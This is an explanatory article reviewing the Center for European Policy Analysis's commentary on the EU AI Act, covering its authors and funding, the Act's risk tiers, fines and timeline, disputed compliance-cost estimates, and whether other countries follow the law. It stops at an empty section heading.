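# Center for European Policy Analysis commentary on the EU AI Act

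## The AI Act and CEPA's writing on it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it entered into force in August 2024, and the EU adopted an amendment in May 2026. It regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is, and general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, according to their capabilities. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, has published commentary on the law since it was a proposal, mostly in the online journal Bandwidth. The recurring arguments in that commentary are that the Act burdens innovation, that few other countries will copy it, and that the EU will struggle to enforce its rules for general-purpose models.

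### CEPA, Bandwidth and the authors

CEPA describes itself as a nonprofit, nonpartisan institution that works to strengthen the transatlantic alliance. It has hubs in London and Brussels, and its four programmes cover tech policy, democracy, defence and defence technology. It is separate from CEPS, the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank that also publishes on AI.

Bandwidth exists, in CEPA's words, to advance "transatlantic cooperation on tech policy". The Act is a small part of its coverage. Of the thirty articles it ran between late July and the start of October 2026, about a dozen dealt with China or Chinese technology and only a few with European regulation. Because of that outlook, Bandwidth tends to judge the Act more by its effect on relations between Brussels and Washington, and on the West's position against China, than by how well it protects the people whom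 AI systems assess.

Bill Echikson edits the journal. His CEPA biography, *Bill Echikson*, describes a long career as a foreign correspondent, followed by six and a half years at Google, where he ran corporate communications for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. ITIF's *William Echikson*, an older profile from a technology policy institute in Washington, lists him as head of the Digital Forum at CEPS, the other think tank. With David Klotsonis, then a CEPA intern, he wrote CEPA's *The Race to AI*, an early article that urged Europe to narrow its definition of risky AI and Washington to start regulating.

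Anda Bologa wrote two of the most direct articles on the Act, *Burying the Brussels Effect* and *The Washington Effect*, in 2025 as a senior researcher at CEPA. According to her CEPA biography, *Anda Bologa*, she negotiated on AI resolutions for the EU's delegation to the United Nations and worked in the Commission's legal service. Kevin Allison, a non-resident senior fellow at CEPA, founded and runs Minerva Technology Futures, an advisory firm specialising in AI and geopolitics. He wrote CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* with Venesa Rugova, an analyst at the firm.

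Outside journalists also write for CEPA. Otto Lanzavecchia, who writes for the Italian outlets Formiche.net and Decode39, wrote *ChatGPT Chills* in the chatbot's first months. Luca Bertuzzi is senior AI correspondent at MLex, a regulatory news service, and previously covered EU technology policy for Euractiv.

### Independence and funding

Every Bandwidth article carries a notice that its opinions are the author's alone and may not represent CEPA's. The notice also cites "a strict intellectual independence policy" covering all of CEPA's projects and publications. The range of views in the journal supports this to some degree. CEPA's *On AI and Tech, the US Must Avoid Europe's Mistakes* treats the Act as "an unfortunate model" for other countries. Pablo Chavez, in *The Quiet US Revolution in AI Regulation*, argued instead that the EU and the US were moving towards a common goal and should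 stop treating regulation as a race.

CEPA publishes a list of its donors, and its *Our Supporters* thanks individuals, corporations, foundations and governments. The list for the 2025 fiscal year includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to Liberty Nation's *Google Promotes Internet Censorship in Europe*, an opinion piece hostile to CEPA. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) supports the claim about Google, listing CEPA among the groups that receive the largest contributions from the company's US policy team.

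How much the companies give is harder to establish. Grantable's *Center for European Policy Analysis*, a profile based on US tax filings, lists $9.4 million in grants to CEPA between 2020 and 2024, more than half of it from the Hirsch Family Foundation. But these filings record grants from foundations and other tax-exempt bodies, so they would not show direct donations from companies. Some of the foundation money is also for work unrelated to AI rules. Carnegie Corporation's *Center for European Policy Analysis* (2026) describes a three-year grant for work against Russian disinformation and other threats to European democracy.

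All five companies build AI models or products that the Act covers, so they have a stake in how people in Washington and Brussels see the law. Their funding is a good reason to check CEPA's articles against the text of the Act, but it does not show that CEPA's authors write what the donors want, so it is a poor reason to dismiss the articles. Liberty Nation made the opposite complaint, that a think tank with Big Tech money was defending European regulation. It mainly cited an article in which Bologa argued that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does not amount to censorship.

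The authors have closer ties to the industry through their own work. Tech Policy Press' contributor page *Anda Bologa* lists her as a non-resident fellow at CEPA and states that she advises leading AI labs on EU regulation, including the code of practice for general-purpose models. Her two 2025 articles on the Act mention only her CEPA post. The page doesn't date the advisory work, so she may not have been doing it when she wrote them. Allison's firm sells policy advice on AI, which his author note discloses. Chavez held policy posts at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft. Such ties are not unusual in technology policy, where people move between companies, governments and think tanks, but they mean that these authors have often encountered the industry's view of compliance while working in or for it.

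CEPA's events draw on the same circle. In May 2024 it held a panel on the Act, security and data flows at an AI expo run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded. CEPA listed three speakers: Jennifer Bachus of the US State Department, Bulgarian member of the European Parliament Eva Maydell, and Nicholas Bramble, Google's head of trade policy. Google was the only company represented. An attendee from the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, reported that Maydell blamed Europe's weak AI investment on its fragmented capital markets and did not think the remedy had to be more regulation. The attendee was not persuaded by either government, and argued that Washington talked of shared values but was building a technology alliance against China, with innovation a secondary concern.

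### What the Act regulates

The Act classifies AI systems by use, not technique. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but much the same software used to rank holiday photographs is not. Bandwidth's early articles blur this distinction a little. Echikson and Klotsonis wrote that the Act labels "different technologies" by risk, and Lanzavecchia wrote of "different types of programming". The distinction matters for any estimate of the Act's burden on companies, because a company's duties depend on what it sells its system to do.

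The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. At the top are nine banned practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping the internet or CCTV footage indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
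- sorting people by biometric data to deduce protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Some of these bans have exceptions, notably the one on police use of biometrics.

High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements before sale. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot, or if it serves a use that the Act lists as sensitive, such as marking exams, sorting CVs or scoring applicants for credit. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. It must then complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. Depending on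 the system, the provider does this itself or hires an outside body.

Below that level, the Act imposes transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The Act places almost no new obligations on all other AI systems, which the European Commission believes make up most of the AI in use.

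The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which Parliament and the Council, the body of national governments, added to the Commission's 2021 proposal during negotiations. All providers of such models must document them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of systemic-risk models, those with the most advanced capabilities, must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show compliance.

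### Fines

Articles 99 and 101 of the Act cap fines at a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap depends on the kind of breach.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Breaking the high-risk or transparency rules | €15 million or 3% |
| Breaking the rules for general-purpose AI models | €15 million or 3% |
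| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

National authorities enforce most of the Act, but only the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 99, fines for small and medium-sized companies are capped at the lower of the two figures rather than the higher. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million that breaks a high-risk rule therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million for the same breach.

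The 7% maximum applies only to banned practices. Bologa cites EU "megafines" of up to 7% of turnover when she compares the Act with South Korea's AI law, where fines are capped at about €21,000. For a company that sells hiring software and neglects its paperwork, the limit is 3%. Her contrast still holds, since the corresponding €15 million figure is some 700 times the Korean maximum, though the gap nearly disappears for a very small European firm.

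### The calendar

The Act takes effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that Parliament and the Council adopted on 29 May 2026, changed the dates of several. The application dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. The right-hand column lists CEPA's articles and its panel beside the stage each addressed.

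| Date | Stage | From CEPA |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | Echikson and Klotsonis, after November 2021 |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | Lanzavecchia, during the negotiations |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach political agreement | CEPA panel, May 2024 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Bologa on the Act's influence abroad, 2025 |
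| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply | |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models apply | Bologa on a possible pause, shortly before this date |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply and enforcement begins | CEPA article on labelling AI content, 10 September 2026 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban applies; older generative systems must mark their output | |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk uses on the Act's list | Allison and Rugova on the proposed delay, after November 2025 |
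| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products | |

Between Parliament's vote and the political agreement, ChatGPT nearly derailed the law, according to David Haber (2024) in *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act*, because negotiators had to decide late in the process what to do about the models behind it. Lanzavecchia had foreseen part of the difficulty, expecting the burden to fall on companies in fields such as healthcare and transport that built ChatGPT into their products. The final Act also puts duties on the company that makes the model.

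In *The Washington Effect*, Bologa thought it most likely that the EU would keep the bans in place and postpone both the general-purpose rules and the high-risk rules by 12 to 24 months. She was right about the high-risk rules, which were delayed by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 for regulated products. But the general-purpose rules took effect on time in August 2025, although the Commission could not impose fines under them for another year.

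She was also right about one cause of the delay. Companies were waiting for harmonised standards, the technical documents that translate the Act's general requirements into engineering practice. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce them by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, but the bodies missed both dates. According to the European Parliament timeline, they had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

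The high-risk rules, the part of the Act that Bandwidth most often calls burdensome, have not yet applied to anyone and will not until at least December 2027. Until then, Bandwidth's claims about their cost are forecasts.

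## The argument that the AI Act holds back innovation

According to articles in Bandwidth, the Act holds back innovation because it treats too much software as risky. On this account, companies must therefore pay to comply before they can sell, which small firms are least able to afford, and investment and talent then move to places with lighter rules.

In CEPA's *The Race to AI*, Echikson and Klotsonis asked the EU to revise its "overly broad definition of 'risky' AI" and warned that the most innovative software development might otherwise leave for North America or Asia. In a 2025 article on the Act's influence abroad, Bologa gave up-front costs as one reason why few governments had copied the law. She contrasted the EU with Britain and Japan, which let companies release a product first and monitor it afterwards. She also thought capital and talent might move.

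Echikson and Klotsonis criticized the US almost as strongly, for taking few concrete regulatory steps and for not signing UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 countries approved in November 2021. They argued that a poor record at home would make it harder for the US to persuade others to adopt ethical principles. They wanted a deal in which Europe narrowed its rules and the US considered some of its own, because a quarrel between democracies would mainly help China.

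### A school and its spreadsheet

To show how far the Act reached, Echikson and Klotsonis gave an example of what Europe could ban. They wrote that a school's admissions office "could be blocked from using a Microsoft Excel macro" to check whether a student was eligible.

They took the example from *More Than Meets The AI*, a paper by Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington institute ITIF. In the paper, the macro looks up an applicant's postcode in a spreadsheet to see whether the child lives in the school's catchment area. Barczentewicz and Mueller classed the macro as high-risk, not banned. High-risk systems are legal, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm. A school that couldn't afford to meet the requirements might still give up its macro, which is closer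 to what Barczentewicz and Mueller feared.

Their reading of the 2021 draft was reasonable. The draft defined AI as software built with any technique on an attached list that produced outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list included machine learning, statistical methods and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". A postcode check for school admissions is simple logic, and the draft classed systems that determine access to education as high-risk. A court might have refused to call such a check artificial intelligence, but the wording gave schools little assurance of that.

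The final Act has no such list. Its definition, quoted in full in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) by the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, covers a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The macro infers nothing, because a member of staff wrote the rule. The Commission's guidelines on the definition exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, according to *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, by the law firm CMS. *What is an AI system*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives Excel as an example of the basic data-processing tools that fall outside the law. The guidelines aren't binding, and ICCL finds them unclear, but the macro is an easy case and falls outside the Act.

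Article 6(3), which was not in the 2021 draft, exempts an AI system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk and does one of four limited jobs, such as a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. A school that uses AI to copy addresses from application forms into a table could rely on this exemption.

The exemption is narrow, though. It doesn't cover systems that profile people, and under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't qualify for it just by adding a human reviewer. It also doesn't cover a component of a larger system if the system's combined output materially influences a decision about an applicant.

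| The school's tool | 2021 draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Macro that checks postcodes against a rule staff wrote | Probably high-risk | Outside the Act |
| AI that only copies addresses into a table | Probably high-risk | Exempt, if separate from the decision |
| AI that ranks applicants | High-risk | High-risk |

Echikson and Klotsonis's other example fails for the same reason. They describe a small business that uses a computer to check whether job applicants hold the right professional licence, but the Act doesn't apply if a person wrote the rule the computer follows.

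Barczentewicz and Mueller also quoted Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who objected that the law would keep AI out of critical infrastructure unless the system could explain itself, which he said no system could do. The draft's requirement was looser. As Barczentewicz and Mueller themselves listed it, a high-risk system had to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output.

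The complaint about scope was fair in 2021, and lawmakers addressed much of it before they passed the Act. They conceded more in 2026, when they acknowledged in the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, that the original definition of a product's "safety component" risked making too many systems high-risk. The new definition leaves out AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or better performance.

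### The €30 billion estimate

Echikson and Klotsonis wrote that the Act could cost Europe's economy "upwards of €30 billion over the next five years". The figure is from a July 2021 study by Benjamin Mueller for the Center for Data Innovation. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) summarises the study. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025.

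Mueller took his cost data from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies had carried out for the Commission. The study estimated what it would cost to bring one imaginary AI product, developed for €170,000, into line with the planned rules. Making it robust and accurate enough came to €10,733, human oversight to €7,764, and record-keeping, information for users and checks on training data to a combined €10,780. The total was €29,277 a year, or about 17% of the product's value.

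Renda and colleagues also forecast AI investment in the EU. Their higher forecast rises from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025, for a five-year total of about €182 billion, 17% of which is €31 billion. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) suggested that Mueller had probably calculated his figures this way. The calculation reproduces his five-year total but gives €11.4 billion for 2025 alone, slightly more than his figure.

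CEPS called the result a gross exaggeration for two reasons. First, most of the costs apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of all AI and the Commission estimated at 5% to 15%. Second, the full 17% applies only to a company that does none of the required work already. Most developers test their products for accuracy even when no law requires it, and the study reduced its estimate for 2025 by 36% to account for this.

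The table adds up the study's yearly figures under different assumptions. The 35% row scales them to match Mueller's claim that about 35% of the economy, by value, was in high-risk sectors.

| Assumption | Cost to the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI is high-risk and no company already does the work | €31.3 billion |
| All AI is high-risk, with a discount for work already done | €24.2 billion |
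| 35% of AI is high-risk, with the discount | €8.5 billion |
| 10% of AI is high-risk, with the discount | €2.4 billion |
| 10% of AI is high-risk, with the discount, plus conformity assessment | €4.4 billion |

The share of AI that counts as high-risk affects the total cost far more than the discount does. Mueller accepted this. "The debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk," he said, in remarks that ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reproduces. He and Barczentewicz objected that nobody had produced evidence for the 10%, and Renda and colleagues had called the real proportion unknown. But Mueller's 35% is too high as a share of AI, because the Act lists particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers marking exams but not planning timetables. Even at 35%, the cost is less than a third of €31 billion.

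Both sides' totals omit some costs. Renda and colleagues did not count outside legal advice or the cost of launching late. Mueller estimated that compliance costs would reduce AI investment by almost 20%, but his €31 billion total excludes the effects of that lost investment, such as slower productivity growth. He and Barczentewicz expected the loss from companies and tools never being created to outweigh the direct costs. They may be right, but ITIF's summary of the study calls these costs unquantifiable.

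The €31 billion figure is a poor estimate of the Act's cost. It was calculated as if every AI system in Europe were high-risk, and it covers five years in which the high-risk rules never applied. CEPS published its reply in September 2021. It had an interest in defending its own study, but its arithmetic is easy to check. Echikson and Klotsonis, writing in December or later, repeated the €30 billion figure without mentioning the reply.

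### Who has to pay an auditor

Bologa wrote that start-ups "must pay auditors" and produce large amounts of technical documentation "before launching a single line of code". Most AI systems need no conformity assessment at all. For high-risk systems, Article 43 of the Act determines who carries it out:

- **Listed uses other than biometrics**, such as hiring, education and credit scoring: the provider assesses its own system, with no outside body.
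- **Biometric systems**: the provider can assess its own system if it follows harmonised standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise it needs an outside body.
- **AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices: an outside body does the assessment, as part of the checks that other EU law already requires for the product.

A start-up that sells CV-sorting software doesn't have to pay an outside assessor. A face-recognition start-up would have to pay one if the rules applied today, because most of the standards don't exist yet. The maker of a surgical robot also needs an assessor, but it would need one even without the AI Act. The European Commission explains that AI in a product is high-risk only if the product must already undergo third-party assessment. The Act does give that assessor more to check, which may raise the fee.

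Bologa is right about the timing, but not about the code. A company can write and test its software freely, but a high-risk system must meet the requirements before it goes on the market. Before its first sale, the CV-sorting company has to complete its technical file and set up a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

Mueller estimated that complying with the Act could cost a small business up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of annual profit for a firm with a turnover of €10 million. This matches the top of Renda and colleagues' range for a company with 100 employees and no quality system: up to €330,050 to set one up and certify the product, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. CEPS replied that a company with an existing system would pay less and that the cost could be spread over later products.

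The range also includes fees for outside audits, which most providers of listed uses won't need. Without those fees, the first-year cost falls from €264,000–€401,000 to about €187,000–€287,000. That would still be roughly a fifth to more than a quarter of Mueller's example company's profits.

Commission staff left quality systems out of their own estimate because, they said, most companies making AI already had one. Barczentewicz and Mueller rightly answered that this describes established companies. A start-up has no quality system. In Renda and colleagues' model, the largest running cost is the salary of one person to look after the system, which is €62,400 a year whether the company employs five people or a hundred. Some of the businesses that Renda and colleagues interviewed thought they might avoid high-risk products. Bologa's claim about auditors is mostly wrong, but compliance does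 burden small firms more, at least those that build high-risk systems.

### Whether companies would leave

Moving abroad doesn't by itself exempt a company from the Act. Article 2 applies the law to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A Berlin start-up that moved to Boston and kept its German customers would have the same duties as before.

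Barczentewicz and Mueller described a more plausible way the Act could hold back innovation. A company could develop and launch its product elsewhere and enter Europe only once it could afford to comply. Europe would then get some products late and lose some of the jobs involved in building them. This could happen, but start-ups have other reasons to begin in the US, and it is hard to separate the Act's effect from those.

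In their article on the Digital Omnibus, Allison and Rugova wrote that over the past decade European politicians had found it easier to expand the digital rulebook than to build a fiscal union, complete a single market for digital services or improve start-ups' access to risk capital. As a result, they argued, Europe's technology companies had struggled to match American and Chinese rivals. The EU planned to invest €20 billion in AI factories over five years, less than a tenth of what the three largest US cloud providers intended to spend on infrastructure in 2025 alone.

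If Allison and Rugova are right, softening the Act would do little to keep start-ups in Europe. A founder in Lisbon would still have fewer investors to approach than one in San Francisco and face a market divided along national lines. The Bulgarian MEP Eva Maydell made a similar point about capital markets at CEPA's 2024 panel.

### Europe's exclusion from Mythos

In a 2026 CEPA article, Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry and the Finnish cybersecurity company WithSecure, wrote about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted companies access so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. European institutions got neither access nor a hands-on briefing.

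Ilves blamed a combination of "a decade of misguided European regulation", a lack of AI expertise in Europe, and Washington's distrust of its allies. She argued that the Act's duties for a model begin when a company places it on the European market, so Anthropic may have avoided them by keeping Mythos in a closed preview. But she did not think fear of fines was the only reason for the closed preview, and she cited no statement from Anthropic about its motives.

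Her remedies focus more on building capability than on changing regulation. She wanted Europe to build a secure laboratory for testing advanced models, create a restricted testing route within the Act, and agree on access with trusted partners including the US, Britain and Ukraine. She argued that relaxing deadlines would help only if Europe used the time to build that capacity.

Her main comparison is with Britain, whose AI Safety Institute tests models and works closely with the US. Either the institute or the lack of an AI Act could explain why Britain is better placed, so the comparison can't show how much the Act is to blame. Ilves thought Europe needed to make its regulation usable rather than abandon it.

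### What compliance has cost so far

Nobody has measured the cost of complying with the high-risk rules, because no company has had to comply yet. Critics still argue largely from the text of the law. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for ITIF five years after Mueller's study, argues from the Act's scope and maximum fines and offers no new estimate of compliance costs. She notes, for example, that regulators would calculate a fine on Microsoft from its whole turnover of $282 billion, of which AI brings in less than 5%. She also expects American companies to bear a disproportionate share of the costs, since they are major suppliers of the models and high-risk systems that Europeans use.

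Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) combined legal analysis with company interviews in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, written for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. According to a policy brief from the project, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), providers of high-risk systems had trouble getting the information they needed to comply, particularly when they built on open-source models. The brief recommends clearer rules and less overlap between laws, without weakening the protection of fundamental rights.

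Late standards add to companies' compliance work. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a company needs six to twelve months to implement a single technical standard, and counts about 35 planned for the Act. Companies that started early had to guess what the standards would require.

The strongest evidence that the Act burdens companies comes from the EU itself. In the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and the Council state that delays to the standards and to the national bodies that oversee assessment had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected", though the recitals give no figure for it. They also eased a duty that had already taken effect, after finding that it weighed particularly on smaller firms. Companies had to ensure that staff working with AI understood it, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.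 The Omnibus also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and extends several of their concessions to somewhat larger ones.

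## Whether other countries follow the AI Act

EU officials hoped that the AI Act would become a model for the rest of the world, as EU privacy law had. Most Bandwidth authors who have written on this doubt it will. They have good reason to doubt that governments will follow the Act, but much less evidence about companies, which can spread EU rules abroad without any new law.

### The Brussels effect

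The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to explain why businesses often follow EU rules even in countries with looser ones. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists the five conditions in her theory:

- **Market size:** companies want to sell in the EU.
- **Regulatory capacity:** the EU can design rules and enforce them.
- **Stringency:** a company that meets the EU's rules will probably meet other countries' rules too.
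- **Inelasticity:** companies can't easily take their business elsewhere to avoid the rules.
- **Non-divisibility:** it isn't practical to make one version of the product for the EU and another for everyone else.

If these conditions hold, companies apply EU rules worldwide because a single product is cheaper. This is the de facto effect. These companies then have a reason to lobby other governments for matching laws, since a conflicting law would force them to change their products again. The de jure effect occurs when governments copy EU law.

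The usual example of both is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler points to the many websites around the world that ask visitors to consent to cookies. Crum (2025) writes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that Apple and Google adopted GDPR standards worldwide, and that the GDPR inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

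Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* stresses that a law's legal reach is separate from its de facto effect. The AI Act binds an American company that sells a high-risk system in Germany, so a company that follows it there is obeying the law. The de facto effect begins when the company gives its customers in Texas the same protections.

### Bertuzzi's test

Bertuzzi wrote for CEPA in December 2023, just after a 36-hour negotiation had produced the political agreement on the Act, that the law was a "make it or break it" test for the Brussels effect. Japan, the UK, India, Israel and other democracies had followed the GDPR, and he thought the Act's success might depend largely on whether they followed the new law too.

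He also saw that companies could apply the EU's rules to all their AI products, apply them only to products distributed in Europe, or stay out of Europe. His test therefore has one part for governments and one for companies. Bandwidth's later articles deal mainly with governments.

### Bologa's survey

Bologa's *Burying the Brussels Effect* (CEPA, 2025) reports that the Act was "inspiring few others". The table gives each country's position as she described it.

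| Country | Position in 2025, according to Bologa | Close to the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | Two AI laws that echo the EU's and seventeen bills, but weak oversight | Yes |
| Canada | A bill in progress since 2022, its final shape uncertain | Yes, if passed |
| Brazil | A bill with three levels of risk, approved by the Senate and on its way to the lower house | Yes, if passed |
| South Korea | A law passed in December 2024, with lighter duties | Partly |
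| UK | Guidance for each sector, no general law | No |
| Japan | Voluntary frameworks | No |
| Switzerland | Targeted changes to existing laws | No |
| Norway | Incorporating the Act into national law | Yes |

She put Australia, New Zealand and Singapore in the same group as Britain and Japan.

The entry for Canada was out of date. The Canadian bill died in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished government bills. Bologa wrote after that, since she describes the Trump administration undoing Biden's AI safety policy.

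Canada has since turned to other digital laws. In June 2026 the government introduced an AI strategy, a privacy bill and a bill to keep under-16s off social media (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). In September the AI minister, Evan Solomon, affirmed that the country would get a technology regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*). Canada still wants to regulate technology companies, but the new bills focus on privacy and child safety, whereas the 2022 bill followed the EU's approach to AI.

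Correcting the entry strengthens Bologa's argument, because it leaves Brazil as the only large economy on her list with an EU-style bill. Norway is adopting the Act, but this is weak evidence of the law's appeal, because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, whose non-EU members must adopt most single-market law as a condition of access.

Her survey omits some influence below the national level. Almada notes that Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that US lawyers described as influenced by the EU's approach. He also writes that Brazil's bill tries to strengthen the EU model's protection of fundamental rights, so a country that follows the Act may end up with a stricter law.

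It was also early to dismiss the Act's influence on other countries. Bologa was writing roughly a year after the Act entered into force, and a cautious government still has had no chance to see how the high-risk rules work.

### Why governments have held back

Bologa offers three explanations: the Act is too complex, it came too early, and it imposes its costs up front.

She cites Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin on the law's complexity. He describes a "patchwork effect" because the law combines product-safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes. This complexity is a plausible deterrent, since a government that copied the text would also need technical standards and trained regulators, and the EU has struggled to get its own standards written. Almada thinks many countries lack the expertise to run the rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models even if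 they wanted them.

The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* addresses similar worries about EU technology law. It argues that the EU can still have a strong influence abroad as long as lawmakers focus on writing good laws and stop trying to maximise the Brussels effect.

Bologa cites Marco Almada and Anca Radu as saying that the EU ran ahead of international efforts such as the G7's Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. She lists this among the reasons why the Act has had little global impact. But in their joint paper on the subject, *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Almada and Radu wrote that the Act "will likely produce a Brussels Effect of its own".

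They worried that countries adopting the EU's text might get less protection than the EU meant to promote. The Act borrows its method from product safety law, which treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This method works for a faulty lift but less well for rights, where many small intrusions can add up to a serious one.

They expected the Act's influence abroad to be uneven. A company can keep selling a banned system wherever it remains legal, so the bans would have little effect outside Europe. They thought the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models were more likely to spread. Almada and Radu also objected that the EU was using the treaty negotiations to push the Council of Europe towards the Act's approach. If so, Switzerland, which rejected the Act in favour of the treaty, may have adopted some of the EU's approach anyway.

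Almada had become more doubtful by March 2025, when he wrote an article alone. He expected the Act to be influential, but less so than the GDPR, because it faced more competition from other regulatory models and active resistance from companies and governments. The article supports Bologa's conclusion much better than the joint paper does, though Almada still expected the Act to have some influence.

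Her point about cost is weaker, because most providers of the high-risk systems listed in the Act can assess their own systems. Still, the cost may put off a government that wants to build up its own AI industry and doesn't look closely at which providers have to hire an outside assessor.

Bologa doesn't discuss a further reason other countries might not copy the AI Act. They had something to gain from copying the GDPR because, as Crum explains, they wanted data to keep flowing to and from the EU. The AI Act offers governments no comparable benefit. A Japanese hiring tool can enter the EU market if the tool itself complies, whatever the law in Japan. The Japanese government therefore has very little reason to copy the Act, even though Japanese companies have a reason to follow it.

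Bologa names two events that could revive the effect. One is a scandal, such as a death caused by an autonomous vehicle, after which politicians might use the EU's law as a template. A scandal over hiring or credit scoring would be a better example, since the Act leaves most requirements for AI in cars to the EU's separate vehicle legislation. The other is that a few large technology companies decide it is cheaper to build everything to EU specifications, which would pass the requirements on to their suppliers without any government having to act.

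### How close South Korea came

South Korea is the most useful case in the survey because its AI Basic Act resembles the EU AI Act more in vocabulary than in substance. The table compares Bologa's account of the Korean law with the EU law.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with extra duties | "High-risk" | "High-impact" |
| Transparency duties | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment | Yes, as part of continuous risk management | Yes, filed with the science ministry |
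| Outside assessment before sale | For some high-risk systems | Voluntary |
| Detailed technical file | Yes | No |
| Banned practices | Nine | None |
| Maximum fine for neglecting these duties | €15 million or 3% of turnover | ₩30 million, about €21,000 |

Korean officials mostly police AI systems already on the market, and can order changes or impose a fine. The law also provides tax breaks and research funding for Korean AI companies.

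Bologa slightly overstates the difference between the Korean and EU laws by contrasting Korea's voluntary certification with compulsory audits in the EU. Neither law requires an outside assessor for CV-sorting software.

The gap between EU and Korean fines grows with a company's turnover. The EU's maximum fine for neglecting a risk assessment is about 14,000 times Korea's for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, but only about three times Korea's for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million. Korea has no equivalent of the EU's maximum fine of 7% of turnover for banned AI practices, because it bans none.

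Whether South Korea's AI law counts as following the EU depends on the theory. The law is a poor match for the Brussels effect, in which the EU's strict standard becomes everyone's standard. Crum prefers experimentalist governance, in which regulators facing an uncertain problem watch one another and copy selectively. South Korea adopted the idea of singling out risky systems but not the EU's pre-sale checks and bans, which is roughly what his theory predicts. But shared vocabulary doesn't prove that a country borrowed from the EU. Almada notes that commentators sometimes describe the Korean law and a Japanese AI bill as products of EU influence, and he leaves open whether they are right.

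### The Washington Pull

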